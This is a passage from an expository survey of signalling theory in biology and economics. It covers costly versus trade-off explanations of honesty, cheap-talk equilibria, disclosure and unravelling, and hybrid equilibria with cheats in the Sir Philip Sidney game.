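| 2 grams | 20 | 9 | 24 | 29 | 34 |
| 3 grams | 30 | 0 | **25** | **30** | **35** |
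| 4 grams | 40 | −11 | 24 | 29 | 34 |

Asking for 3 grams is best whether honest chicks lose 5, lose nothing or gain 5. Számadó and colleagues also try a *D* that rises and falls in waves as need increases, and honesty is still stable.

In Grafen's model, fitness is mating success multiplied by survival, and the two terms are less independent. The slope must then be proportional to *D*. At the honest level, a further increase in display that raises mating success by 1% must lower survival by 1%. Honest signals can still be costly, free or beneficial.

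Számadó and colleagues trace Grafen's conclusion about cost to the further assumptions that a signal's cost rises steadily with its strength and that the worst signallers send no signal and incur no cost. These assumptions, not the requirements of honesty, make honest signalling costly for everyone else.

The assumptions are not far-fetched, however. If the formula in the chick example held for every request, a chick that asked for no food would receive a bonus of 21 when *D* is 0, and it is hard to see where this bonus would come from. If not begging brought the chick nothing, *D* would have to be −21, and honest begging would be costly. The chick could avoid most of this cost only if its costs stayed low until just before the honest request, as in the equilibria that Lachmann and his colleagues found. Honest signals can have no cost in theory, but whether they do in a particular species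 depends on how the cost of signalling changes with the size of the signal.

### Trade-offs instead of costs

In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) propose that biologists stop explaining honesty by cost altogether and use *signalling trade-off theory* instead. Unlike a cost, which is a single quantity, a trade-off is a relation between two quantities in which raising one lowers the other, and both can be benefits. In Grafen's model, for example, survival and mating success both contribute to fitness, and more display increases mating success but reduces survival.

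According to the theory, signals are honest when different types face different trade-offs. The trade-off is like an exchange rate between survival and mating, with high types giving up less survival for each extra mating. If all types face the same trade-off, they all do best with the same signal, and the receiver learns nothing from it.

The theory also makes predictions about deception. An edible butterfly can copy the wing pattern of a poisonous species because the pattern is no harder for it to produce. An animal close to death has little to lose, so it may display more strongly than its condition warrants. Many studies, though not all, have found such increases. A costly signal may still be deceptive. A bird that pretends to have a broken wing takes a risk by drawing the predator towards itself.

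Part of the trade-off theory is close to true by definition, although its proponents insist that it is "not merely a semantic quibble". If a signaller at equilibrium would benefit from a better response but doesn't signal more strongly, then signalling more strongly must involve giving something up, so finding a trade-off in every honest signalling system would be no great surprise. The claim that types must face *different* trade-offs is more substantive, but Spence's differential cost and the differential benefit in models of begging already cover much of it. The theory's main practical contribution is the advice to measure what an animal gains from extra display as well as what it loses.

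### A test with 196 students

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) compared the two explanations in a computer laboratory in Budapest. In each round, some of the 196 students were signallers and the rest were receivers. The computer randomly made each signaller high or low quality. The signaller chose one of two symbols, and the receiver then decided whether to hand over a resource. The resource was worth 1,200 forints to every signaller. Receivers earned 1,200 forints for giving it to a high-quality signaller or refusing it to a low-quality one. Afterwards they learned whether they had been right. Each game lasted 20 rounds, with new roles and partners every round.

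The nine treatments combined three kinds of trade-off with three equilibrium costs. With no trade-off, both symbols had the same price. With a uniform trade-off, the "high" symbol cost every signaller 1,500 forints more than the "low" one. With a condition-dependent trade-off, it cost low-quality signallers 1,500 more but high-quality signallers only 200 more. Under each kind of trade-off, high-quality signallers who sent the high symbol paid 100 forints in one treatment, paid nothing in another and received 100 in the third.

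| Treatments | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| No trade-off | 49% | 48% |
| Uniform trade-off | 56% | 52% |
| Condition-dependent trade-off | 71% | 58% |
| Honest signallers receive 100 | 59% | 55% |
| Honest signallers pay nothing | 57% | 53% |
| Honest signallers pay 100 | 60% | 52% |

The kind of trade-off affected honesty greatly and the equilibrium cost hardly at all. The general solution predicts this, because the experimenters in effect changed *D* without changing the slope.

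Honest signallers in the experiment still gave up money. In the condition-dependent treatment where they received 100 forints, they would have received 300 for sending the low symbol. Honesty therefore had an opportunity cost of 200 forints, as it did in the other two condition-dependent treatments. The results count against the idea that honest signallers must make a net loss, but they don't settle whether a signal can work when honest signallers give up nothing by sending it.

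Signalling was also not fully honest. By the last rounds of the condition-dependent games, more than 90% of low-quality signallers kept to the low symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality signallers used the high one. The threat of losing money stopped most people from cheating, but many who could have gained by using the high symbol did not. Receivers did even worse. They would have been right 71% of the time if they had believed every signal, but they gave the resource to more than a third of the signallers who sent the low symbol.

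Some people tried to communicate even when they gained nothing by it. Under the uniform trade-off, the high symbol cost more than the resource was worth, yet high-quality signallers chose it more often than low-quality ones. In the games with no trade-off, groups developed their own conventions about what the symbols meant. These conventions differed between groups, so they cancelled out in the overall figures, and receivers still did no better than chance. The paper suggests that switching roles gave everyone a reason to want a working code, or that some people prefer to tell the truth.

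### How much of the dispute is about words?

Defenders of costly signalling say the theory doesn't need the claim its critics attack, that honest signals must be costly. Fraser takes the theory's central idea to be that signals can be reliable if deception is possible but not profitable. He thinks people who require honest signals to be costly are confusing the theory with some of its versions. He counts a signal that is free for the honest as a costly signal if others punish those who fake it.

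Jay Biernaskie, Grafen and Jennifer Perry took a similar view in 2014. Számadó and colleagues quote them as saying that the fundamental aspect of the theory is "the potential cost of faking a dishonest signal". Grafen thus co-wrote an account in which honest signalling may cost very little. Zahavi too had written in 1987 that a reliable signal costs a cheat more than an honest individual. But in a 1997 book with Avishag Zahavi, he wrote that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". Fromhage (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, notes that Zahavi used the word "handicap" for several distinct ideas, some of which do not fit Darwinian logic.

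Both sides accept that cheats must stand to lose more than they would gain. They disagree about whether to call a theory built on this "costly signalling", but that is a dispute about wording. The critics are right on two points of substance, that no model shows selection favouring signals because they are wasteful, and that honest signallers do not always bear a cost.

The confusion has also affected what biologists measure. Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which the peacock's train did not hinder movement, and males with longer trains took off faster. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that the train must be a heavy burden, but they do not show that it has no cost, because a strong male can bear a costly ornament and still outperform weaker ones, as in Grafen's example. Even a reliable measurement of the cost to a strong peacock would not show how much a weak one would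 lose by growing the same train.

To find out what cheating would cost, researchers have to make animals cheat. *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, a study of cooperative fish, recommends forcing individuals to display signals that do not match their condition and measuring the cost. McQueen (2021) did something like this with a wild bird in which females prefer males that turn blue early. Testosterone implants made males moult in winter and turn blue six weeks before the control group. Males with implants moulted in poorer condition and were more likely to have lice, but McQueen found no harm to their immune function or survival. Young males, which never turn blue early in nature, did not suffer more than adults, but they moulted later than adults despite the implants. Their age seems to have limited how far they could fake the signal, regardless of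 the cost.

### Signals that nobody can fake

An *index* is a signal that is hard or impossible to fake because it is physically or causally linked to the quality it shows. A small toad cannot croak as deeply as a large one, and the resonant frequencies of a red deer's roar are thought to depend on the length of its vocal tract. John Maynard Smith and David Harper treated indices as a separate explanation of honesty. On their account, a small toad's croak is honest because the toad has no alternative, so the explanation does not depend on cheating being costly.

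In terms of the cost curve, an index looks like an extreme trade-off. Suppose the curve is flat up to the honest level and rises beyond it. If the rise is made steeper and steeper, the curve becomes vertical in the limit. Honest signallers then bear no extra cost, and no reward is large enough to make exaggeration worthwhile. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an animal is unable to exaggerate or would just find it too costly. Some biologists say a weak stag is physically unable to roar like a strong one, while Nadav Nur and Oren Hasson argued that he could, but at too high a cost to himself.

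The physical link between a toad's size and the depth of its voice also needs an evolutionary explanation. A mutant toad with an unusually deep voice for its size could frighten off rivals, so selection might be expected to favour such toads. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry added signal development to a costly signalling model and found that selection can favour indices, which are signals physically tied to the quality they advertise, because dishonesty is costly. They concluded that an index is one mechanism that keeps signals honest, and that the cost of dishonesty explains why the mechanism evolved. Számadó and colleagues agree that physical constraints are a mechanism, but they think trade-offs, not costs, provide the evolutionary explanation.

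*A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) placed low-cost and costly signals on a single scale. The model starts with a trait that already increases with quality for reasons unrelated to signalling. For example, strong birds might fly best with slightly longer tails. Females can use tail length as a cue to quality, and males then benefit from growing longer tails than they need for flight. Depending on circumstances, the result ranges from a low-cost signal hardly different from the original cue to a costly exaggeration.

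*Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* describes a computer model of bacteria at the low-cost end of this scale. Cells that cooperate produce a basic signal at no cost, while cells that signal without cooperating incur a cost. Dishonest cells survived only when the costs of signalling and responding were both very low, and even then they were rare. The signal is causally linked to cooperation, as an index is, but a cell can fake it at a cost.

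The distinction between an index and an ordinary trade-off is still useful, because the two respond differently when the reward for cheating rises. If sound cars sold for $9,900 instead of $9,000, a guarantee that costs the owner of a bad car $6,000 would raise its price by $6,400. The owner would then profit from giving one, and buyers could no longer use guarantees to identify sound cars. A small toad, by contrast, can't croak more deeply this season, however large the reward. Over many generations, a large enough reward might favour toads with bigger voice boxes for their size, and the honesty of their croaks would then depend on the cost of growing a bigger voice box.

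## When can words that cost nothing be believed?

A waiter cannot check whether a diner who asks for a rare steak really wants one, but he believes the diner because lying would only get the diner the wrong steak. Economists call this *cheap talk*, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked directly.

Hurd's conditions for honest signalling allow for cheap talk. A signal that costs nothing can separate high types from low types if being taken for a high type benefits high types and harms low types. The claim "this car is sound" does not meet this condition, because owners of bad cars also gain when buyers believe it.

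Many signallers fall between the diner and the car owner, wanting roughly but not exactly what the receiver wants. Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that cheap talk has different effects when interests coincide and when they are opposed. According to Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), curiosity about the cases in between led to the standard model, which Sobel and Crawford published two decades later in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

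### An adviser with a bias

Suppose a minister has to decide how much to spend on flood defences. The right amount from the minister's point of view, *t*, is somewhere between 0 and 1, in units of £100 million, and every value is equally likely. An adviser knows *t* and sends the minister a message about it. The minister, who does not know *t*, then spends *y*. Each of them loses the square of the gap between *y* and the amount they wanted:

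minister's payoff = −(*y* − *t*)²

adviser's payoff = −(*y* − *t* − *b*)²

The adviser and the minister both want to spend more when the flood risk is greater, but the adviser always wants to spend *b* more than the minister. The minister knows the size of this bias. In signalling theory, the adviser is the signaller, the minister is the receiver, and *t* is the signaller's type.

Suppose *b* is 0.12. If the minister believed every figure, an adviser who knew that *t* was 0.40 would report 0.52 and get exactly the spending they wanted. The minister could subtract 0.12 from every report, but the adviser would then add 0.24. However much the minister subtracts, the adviser gains by adding 0.12 more, so the adviser cannot credibly report *t* exactly.

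The minister may still believe the adviser about something less precise, such as whether *t* is "low" or "high". Suppose the adviser says "low" when *t* is below a cut-off *c* and "high" when it is above. A minister who hears "low" knows only that *t* is between 0 and *c*, and does best to spend the average, *c*/2. After "high", the best amount is (1 + *c*)/2.

A cut-off of 0.5 does not work. The minister would spend 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". If *t* were 0.45, the adviser would want to spend 0.57, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, and would say "high". The adviser would do the same for any *t* between 0.38 and 0.5.

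At a cut-off that works, the adviser must like the two messages equally when *t* is exactly *c*. The adviser then wants to spend *c* + *b*, so this amount must be halfway between the two amounts the minister might spend:

*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2]

Solving for *c* gives ½ − 2*b*, which is 0.26 when the bias is 0.12. The minister spends 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high".

If *t* is 0.20, the adviser wants to spend 0.32. Saying "low" leaves spending 0.19 short of that, but saying "high" takes it 0.31 over. The adviser would like to exaggerate slightly, but the only exaggeration available is too big, so the adviser says "low", which is true. If *t* is 0.30, the adviser wants to spend 0.42 and prefers to say "high", which is also true.

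### How many messages can be credible?

With a cut-off of 0.26, the lower interval is 0.26 long and the upper one is 0.74 long, a difference of 0.48, or four times the bias. When there are more than two messages, each interval is also 4*b* longer than the one below it.

The minister spends the midpoint of whichever interval the adviser names. At the boundary between two neighbouring intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between naming one and naming the other, so the two midpoints must average *b* above the boundary. This puts the upper midpoint 2*b* further from the boundary than the lower one. Each midpoint is half an interval's length from the boundary, so the upper interval must be 4*b* longer. An adviser who always wants more spending can therefore make fairly precise claims when *t* is low but only vague ones when *t* is high.

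The growing intervals must all fit between 0 and 1. If there are *N* of them and the first has length *ℓ*, their lengths add up to

*Nℓ* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1

The first interval must have a positive length, so *N* messages are possible only if *b* is less than 1/[2*N*(*N* − 1)]. Two messages therefore require a bias below 1/4, and three require a bias below 1/12 (lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare). The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) used the first four of these biases to test language models as advisers. The typical error is the square root of the minister's average loss.

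| Bias | Credible messages | Cut-offs | Minister's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

The minister learns less as the adviser's bias grows, and even a small bias can hide a lot of information. When the adviser wants to spend only 0.01 more than the minister, the minister's typical error is almost six times that difference. An extra message can also add very little information. With a bias of 0.08, the lowest of the three messages applies to little more than 1% of cases, so the minister would do almost as well with two.

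Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibria take this interval form under much more general assumptions about payoffs and probabilities. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem was right.

### Will anyone listen?

For any bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the minister ignores the adviser and always spends 0.5. The adviser then has no reason to prefer one message to another and may as well always send the same one, which gives the minister no reason to listen. Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*. It is a kind of pooling equilibrium, and it is the only equilibrium when the bias is 0.25 or more.

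Both sides would rather avoid babbling. The minister's spending is right on average in every equilibrium, so the adviser's messages cannot raise average spending. Wolitzky shows that the adviser's average loss is always the minister's plus *b*². With a bias of 0.12, the adviser's loss is 0.098 under babbling and 0.050 with two messages. It would be only 0.014 if the adviser could not lie. The adviser is worse off because the minister knows that lying would be tempting, just as the owner of a sound car is worse off because buyers know the same about sellers.

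Sobel and Crawford argued informally that people would settle on the most informative equilibrium. Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel later supported this by arguing that the minister should believe an adviser who always wants more spending but admits that *t* is 0. Suppose *t* is 0 and the bias is 0.12, so the adviser wants to spend 0.12. In the babbling equilibrium the minister spends 0.5, so the adviser would rather admit the truth and get 0. With two messages the minister spends 0.13, which is so close to what the adviser wants that there is no reason to admit it. When all values of *t* are equally likely and losses are squared, the equilibrium with the most messages is the only one in which an adviser who knows that *t* is 0 would not prefer to admit it.

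In laboratory versions of the game, people reveal less as their interests diverge. But in the studies that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, people often reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows, perhaps because some of them dislike lying.

Signallers who always want the same response can sometimes be believed too, if they have more than one thing to talk about. Wolitzky describes an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh that applies to a dealer with two cars and a customer who wants at most one. The dealer wants to sell a car and does not care which. Suppose each car's value to the customer, after paying for it, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of walking away. If the dealer says nothing, the customer expects either car to be worth ½ and buys half the time. If the dealer truthfully says which car is better, the customer expects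 that car to be worth ⅔ and buys two thirds of the time.

The dealer would neither gain nor lose by naming the worse car, because the customer would be equally likely to buy whichever car the dealer recommended. Even a slight private reason to get rid of one car could decide which one the dealer recommends, so Wolitzky questions how robust such equilibria are.

### Employers who said what they would pay

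Horton, Johari and Kircher (2024), in *Sorting through Cheap Talk*, studied free messages in a real market. In 2013, an online platform for freelance work asked employers who posted hourly jobs to choose one of three labels. "Entry Level ($)" meant they wanted the lowest rates, "Intermediate ($$)" meant they wanted a mix of experience and value, and "Expert ($$$)" meant they would pay more for the most experienced workers. The label cost nothing, and an employer who chose "Expert" could still hire a beginner. Workers who could see the labels could use them to decide where to apply and what wage to ask for.

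The experiment ran from July to December and included 50,877 employers, whom the platform randomly assigned to groups. The platform told some employers that workers would see their label, others that workers would not, and the rest that workers might. For this last group, it decided at random whether to show the label.

Comparing the groups that knew in advance whether applicants would see their labels tests whether employers were honest. Employers whose labels would stay hidden had no reason to misstate what they wanted, and their choices varied sensibly with the kind of work. About 59% of those hiring for administrative support chose "Entry Level", compared with about 20% of those hiring for networking and information systems. Employers whose labels would be shown should have chosen differently if they were trying to manipulate applicants, but Horton and colleagues detected no difference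 in any category of work. This test would miss lies that cancelled out, such as equal numbers of employers overstating and understating what they would pay.

Some employers chose a label without knowing whether workers would see it. Among those who chose the same label, employers whose label was visible to workers differed only by chance from those whose label was hidden. The table shows how the averages changed when workers could see the label.

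| Label | Applicants' past earnings | Wage applicants asked for | Past earnings of workers hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry Level | −18% | −13% | −23% |
| Intermediate | +5% | +4% | +4% |
| Expert | +7% | +10% | +3% |

Experienced workers moved towards employers who said they would pay for experience and away from those who said they would not. The two increases in the last column are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but the fall for entry-level jobs is clear. When the label was visible, the same worker also asked for about 10% less from an entry-level employer and 7% more from one looking for an expert.

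Showing the labels reduced applications by 2% to 5%, depending on the groups compared, but did not detectably reduce the number of jobs filled. Across the whole experiment, hours worked per filled job rose by 4.6% and total pay by 2.7%. Horton and colleagues interpret the extra hours as a sign of better matches, because employers decide how long a job continues.

The workers' response explains why employers did not gain by misstating the level of experience they wanted. An employer with a simple job and a small budget could choose "Expert" and attract more experienced applicants, who would ask for more money. An employer with a difficult job could choose "Entry Level" and get cheaper offers, but from less experienced people. In the model that accompanies the experiment, both employers do best by telling the truth if they differ enough in how much they value ability. If they are nearly alike,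 at least one generally does better by misstating. As with the adviser, exaggerating is unattractive only if it brings a response the signaller does not want.

Employers showed little sign of becoming less honest as they learned how to use the labels. By their tenth job, they were only 2 percentage points more likely to choose "Expert", whether or not workers could see the label. After the experiment, the platform showed all labels, and the proportions stayed fairly stable into 2015.

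How much the whole market gained is less certain. Employers in different groups were competing for the same workers, so some of the benefit to those with visible labels may have been a loss to the others. *Cheap Talk Messages for Market Design* (Horton, Johari and Kircher, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, also disclosed that Horton was a consultant to the company and that Johari had been an employee and then an adviser at the time of the experiment.

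### Claims that can be checked

Labels like these would not help the owner of a sound car, because every owner wants the highest price. Evidence might help. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from the family of models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced in 1981, in which signallers can withhold information but cannot lie.

In a hypothetical market, five equally common kinds of used car are worth $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000 to buyers. Every owner has a mechanic's report that proves what the car is worth, and can show or hide it. Buyers pay what they expect a car to be worth, and every owner is willing to sell at that price.

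If nobody showed a report, every car would sell for the average value, $6,000, so the owner of a $10,000 car would do better by showing the report. The average value of the remaining cars would then be $5,000, so the owners of $8,000 cars would show their reports too. That would lower the average to $4,000, and the owners of $6,000 cars would show theirs. The average would then fall to $3,000, and the owners of $4,000 cars would do the same. Only the owners of the worst cars would show no report, and buyers would pay them $2,000.

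Economists call this process *unravelling*. As in Akerlof's market, the best cars leave first, but here they leave only the group with hidden reports and sell for what they are worth, so buyers end up knowing the value of every car. This works even if buyers and owners share no interests, as long as buyers treat a missing report as bad news.

The argument assumes, among other things, that showing a report is free. If it cost $1,500, the owner of a $4,000 car would keep only $2,500 after showing it, which is less than the $3,000 that buyers would pay for a car from the worst two groups. Unravelling would stop there, with both groups hiding their reports.

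Buyers must also know that the owner has a report to show. Suppose half of all owners, whatever the quality of their car, never had one. Buyers then couldn't tell whether a seller was hiding a report or never had one, and they would pay about $5,140 for a car without a report. Owners who knew their cars were worth $2,000 or $4,000 could withhold their reports and get the same price as owners who didn't know what their cars were worth.

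The reports must also be genuine, and buyers must know which results owners would want to hide. Finally, buyers have to work out what a missing report implies, and laboratory evidence suggests that many people infer too little from one. In a simple game run by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, signallers disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

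The signallers seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Similarly, if buyers offered $4,500 for any car without a report, the owners of $2,000 and $4,000 cars would be right to hide their reports, and buyers would lose an average of $1,500 on each of these cars. Someone who buys a used car every ten years has little chance to learn from such losses.

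## How much cheating can a signalling system survive?

In Spence's job market, employers could rely on schooling because every low type found it harder than every high type did. Suppose that one low type in ten is good at exams and gets through school at the same cost as a high type. Half of all applicants are high types, and employers require 1.5 units of schooling. This costs 0.75 for high types and for low types who are good at exams, and 1.5 for other low types. About 91% of the people with enough schooling are high types, so employers pay them all 1.91. That is 0.91 more than people without enough schooling get, which covers a cost of 0.75 but not 1.5. Nobody gains by changing strategy alone, so some low types can pass for high types indefinitely without destroying the signal.

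Johnstone and Grafen (1993), in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle*, made a similar argument about animals. If signallers use several strategies at equilibrium, as the two kinds of low type do here, the cost of signalling cannot rule out dishonesty entirely, and signals need to be honest only "on average". They showed formally that this can happen, and concluded that perfect honesty will almost never occur.

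Számadó and colleagues go further, and maintain that signals can persist without being honest even on average. Whether the two claims conflict depends on what "on average" means. Suppose a receiver loses *M* by ignoring a true signal and *F* by heeding a false one. If a fraction *t* of signals are true, heeding them pays when *t* × *M* is greater than (1 − *t*) × *F*, or

*t* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If ignoring a true alarm is 99 times as harmful to a bird as an unnecessary dash for cover, the bird should respond to alarms as long as more than 1% of them are true. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of wild capuchin monkeys, uses the same comparison to explain how a high rate of false alarms can be stable.

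Almost all the alarms in such a flock could be false. They would still be honest on average if that means that receivers gain by responding, but not if it means that most signals are true. Számadó's claim is easy to accept if honesty means that most signals are true. It is harder to accept as a description of a stable system if honesty means that receivers gain by responding, because receivers that lose by responding do better to ignore the signals.

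### The Sir Philip Sidney game

The threshold shows how much cheating receivers can tolerate, but not how much will occur. To study how much will occur, biologists often use the Sir Philip Sidney game, which John Maynard Smith published in 1991 as a simplified version of Grafen's model. He named it after an Elizabethan soldier and poet who, when wounded, is said to have given his water to a man in greater need.

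In the version Kane and Zollman use, a chick is either needy or healthy, and only the chick knows which. It can beg at a cost of *c* or stay silent at no cost. The parent then keeps a piece of food or gives it to the chick. A chick that gets the food has a fitness of 1. Going without lowers its fitness by *a* if it is needy and by a smaller amount, *b*, if it is healthy. Giving up the food lowers the parent's fitness from 1 to 1 − *d*. Because parent and chick share genes, the inclusive fitness of each is its own fitness plus *k* times the other's.

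Let *a* be 0.8, *b* be 0.4, *d* be 0.3 and *k* be a half. A parent that feeds a needy chick gains half of 0.8 and loses 0.3, for a net gain of 0.1. A parent that feeds a healthy chick gains half of 0.4 and loses 0.3, for a net loss of 0.1. The parent therefore does best to feed only needy chicks. The chick counts the parent's loss of 0.3 as 0.15, so both kinds of chick want the food, which is worth 0.65 to a needy chick and 0.25 to a healthy one.

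For begging to be fully honest, its cost must deter healthy chicks but not needy ones:

*b* − *kd* ≤ *c* ≤ *a* − *kd*

With these numbers, begging stays honest only if its cost is between 0.25 and 0.65. The cost is the same for all chicks, but needy chicks gain more from being fed, so only they benefit from begging. Every needy chick still has to bear a cost of at least 0.25 to get fed.

Honest signalling can leave both sides worse off than no signalling. Suppose 60% of chicks are needy and begging costs 0.25. If chicks beg honestly, the average fitness, counting each side's stake in the other, is 1.10 for chicks and 1.165 for parents. If parents fed every chick and no chick begged, the averages would be 1.35 and 1.20. According to Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* (2013), the biologist Carl Bergstrom and his colleagues raised this puzzle in 1997, asking how honest signalling would evolve if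 it costs so much that both sides would be better off without it.

Field evidence raised another difficulty. According to Quanta Magazine, careful experiments found that begging has a low cost for most bird species. Such a low cost should not deter healthy chicks from begging, yet parents still feed chicks that beg.

### An equilibrium that includes cheats

Kevin Zollman, Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger proposed in 2013 that many animal signals are only partly honest, in a hybrid equilibrium like the one on the used-car lot. A simpler game shows how much cheating to expect. Suppose 40% of signallers are high types. A receiver gains 1 by accepting a high type, loses 1 by accepting a low type, and gets nothing by refusing either. Any signaller gains 1 by being accepted. The signal costs a low type 0.3 and a high type 0.1.

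The cost of 0.3 is too small to prevent cheating. If receivers accepted everyone who signalled, a low type would gain 0.7 by signalling. But as more low types signal, receivers gain less from accepting signallers. The table shows the results for receivers who meet 100 signallers and accept them all.

| Low types that signal | Signals that are true | Receivers' total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40 |
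| One third | 67% | 20 |
| Two thirds | 50% | 0 |
| All | 40% | −20 |

When two thirds of low types signal, receivers do equally well on average by accepting or refusing. If they accept 30% of signals, a low type that signals has a 30% chance of winning 1 at a cost of 0.3, so it does equally well on average by cheating or staying silent. High types gain an average of 0.2 by signalling, so they always do. These proportions make up the hybrid equilibrium. If more low types cheated, receivers would accept fewer signals, and low types would lose on average by cheating.

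The signal carries information, because it raises the chance that a signaller is a high type from 40% to 50%. But receivers do no better than if they ignored everyone, because cheating removes the whole gain of 40 per 100 signallers that full honesty would have brought them. The share of signals that are true has fallen exactly to the threshold *F*/(*F* + *M*), which is a half when each mistake loses the receiver 1. A signal at a hybrid equilibrium is therefore on the edge of being honest, in the sense that receivers gain by responding. Only the high types are better off than they would be without the signal.

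If the cost of a false signal rose to 0.6, receivers would accept 60% of signals, but two thirds of low types would still cheat because the greater chance of success would offset the higher cost. High types would benefit because more of their signals would succeed. Cheating stops only when its cost exceeds the full prize of 1, which makes a separating equilibrium possible.

The amount of cheating depends instead on how many low types there are and how much they harm receivers. If a receiver lost 4 instead of 1 by accepting a low type, only a sixth of low types would signal, and 80% of signals would come from high types. If the loss were only half the gain from accepting a high type, receivers would do best to accept everyone, whether or not they signalled.

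The game with the chicks can have the same equilibrium. If 40% of chicks are needy and begging costs 0.075, two thirds of healthy chicks beg and parents respond to 30% of begging. That cost is less than a third of the minimum that could make begging fully honest. This could explain why biologists find low-cost signals that are still somewhat informative, even when interests conflict.

### Do populations reach a hybrid equilibrium?

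Kane and Zollman used computer simulations to see which equilibrium evolution is likely to produce. They generated 1,000 versions of the Sir Philip Sidney game in which fully honest begging was an equilibrium, with random values for need, relatedness and the various costs. They ran each version from 1,000 starting populations, each a random mixture of strategies, and strategies that did better than average spread. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting populations evolved honest begging. Honest begging was more likely to evolve when begging cost little more than the minimum needed for honesty.

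They then generated 1,000 games in which begging cost too little to be fully honest. Hybrid equilibria evolved much more often in these games than honest begging had in the first set. To compare the two directly, Kane and Zollman also gave chicks a choice between a low-cost signal and a high-cost one. In the vast majority of these games, more starting populations reached the hybrid equilibrium with the low-cost signal than full honesty with the high-cost one. The exceptions were games where both signals cost very little. When the low-cost signal costs almost nothing, the hybrid equilibrium lies close to one in which parents never feed the chick, and populations have difficulty reaching it.

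These results make hybrids plausible, but they do not show how common hybrids are in nature, where neither the costs of signalling nor the starting populations are random. The game also has only two levels of need, and Kane and Zollman noted that little was known about whether similar equilibria exist when need varies continuously, as quality does in Grafen's model.

Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, found a similar pattern in Spence's job market. Suppose half of applicants are high types and employers require 0.5 units of schooling, which is too little to deter low types. In the hybrid equilibrium, all high types and half of low types get the schooling. Half of employers trust it and pay 2 to applicants with it and 1 to those without. The other employers ignore it and pay everyone the average, 1.5.

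Wagner simulated employers and workers who copied successful people, and others who chose the best response to what everyone else was doing. More starting points led to the hybrid equilibrium, or to cycles around it, than to a separating equilibrium, and many led to pooling. But these employers could only trust schooling completely or ignore it, whereas an employer who could pay any wage would offer people with schooling 1.67, because two thirds of them are high types in this example.

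Populations often circle a hybrid equilibrium instead of settling on it. When cheats are rare, receivers become more trusting, which encourages cheating until receivers grow wary and cheating declines again. In the simplest models of evolution, these cycles never end. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2024), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, added the random noise that affects real populations. Evolution still drew their simulated populations towards hybrids, but the proportions of cheats and trusting receivers often swung widely around the predicted values. Of the four learning algorithms that Sahitaj and colleagues tested, three failed to settle on a hybrid equilibrium, and the fourth did so only from some starting points. A biologist who measured cheating only once might therefore get a figure far from the long-run average.

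Researchers have disagreed more sharply about whether bluffing can evolve in contests. In Magnus Enquist's 1985 model, two animals, each weak or strong, send one of two free signals and then decide whether to fight. In the honest equilibrium, strong animals send one signal and weak animals the other, and weak animals give way to strong ones. A weak animal that bluffs can scare off other weak animals, but it risks an attack from a strong one. Szabolcs Számadó argued in 2000 that honest and bluffing weak animals can coexist.

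Simulations have given conflicting results on whether bluffing can evolve. Szalai and Számadó found many equilibria with bluffers in 2009, but Hamblin and Hurd found that no signalling evolved when populations began with random strategies. In 2013, Helgesen and colleagues even said that no working model of such mixed bluffing existed. In *When honesty and cheating pay off* (2017), Számadó investigated why the results differed by allowing all 36 possible kinds of behaviour to evolve and varying the starting populations and payoffs. Both honest equilibria and equilibria with bluffers evolved readily, but they were more likely when the population began with eight strategies than with a random mixture of all 36. The starting population and the costs of fighting mattered most. Bluffing can therefore evolve in this model, but whether it does in a particular species depends on facts about its history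 that are hard to recover.

People can also convey some information when some of them have a reason to cheat. Rubin and colleagues, in *Communication without common interest* (2020), had people play a signalling game in which the signal cost too little to align the players' interests. The signals still carried some information, as the theory of hybrid equilibria predicts.

### Programs that gave without a signal

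The Sir Philip Sidney game has another equilibrium, in which the donor always gives and nobody signals. It was better for both parent and chick in the earlier example where 60% of chicks were needy. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) found that computer programs often learned this behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that bring higher rewards.

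One program played the donor, which had some water, and the other played a relative that might be thirsty. The relative could send a weak signal, send a strong signal or stay silent. Each pair played 500 rounds, acting at random for the first 50. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of payoffs. The table shows the strategy each side learned most often under the learning settings that worked best.

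| Relatedness | Donor's chance of survival if it gives | Relative's chance of survival without water if not thirsty | Donor | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Always keeps (97% of runs) | Never signals (83%) |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Always gives (95%) | Never signals (46%) |
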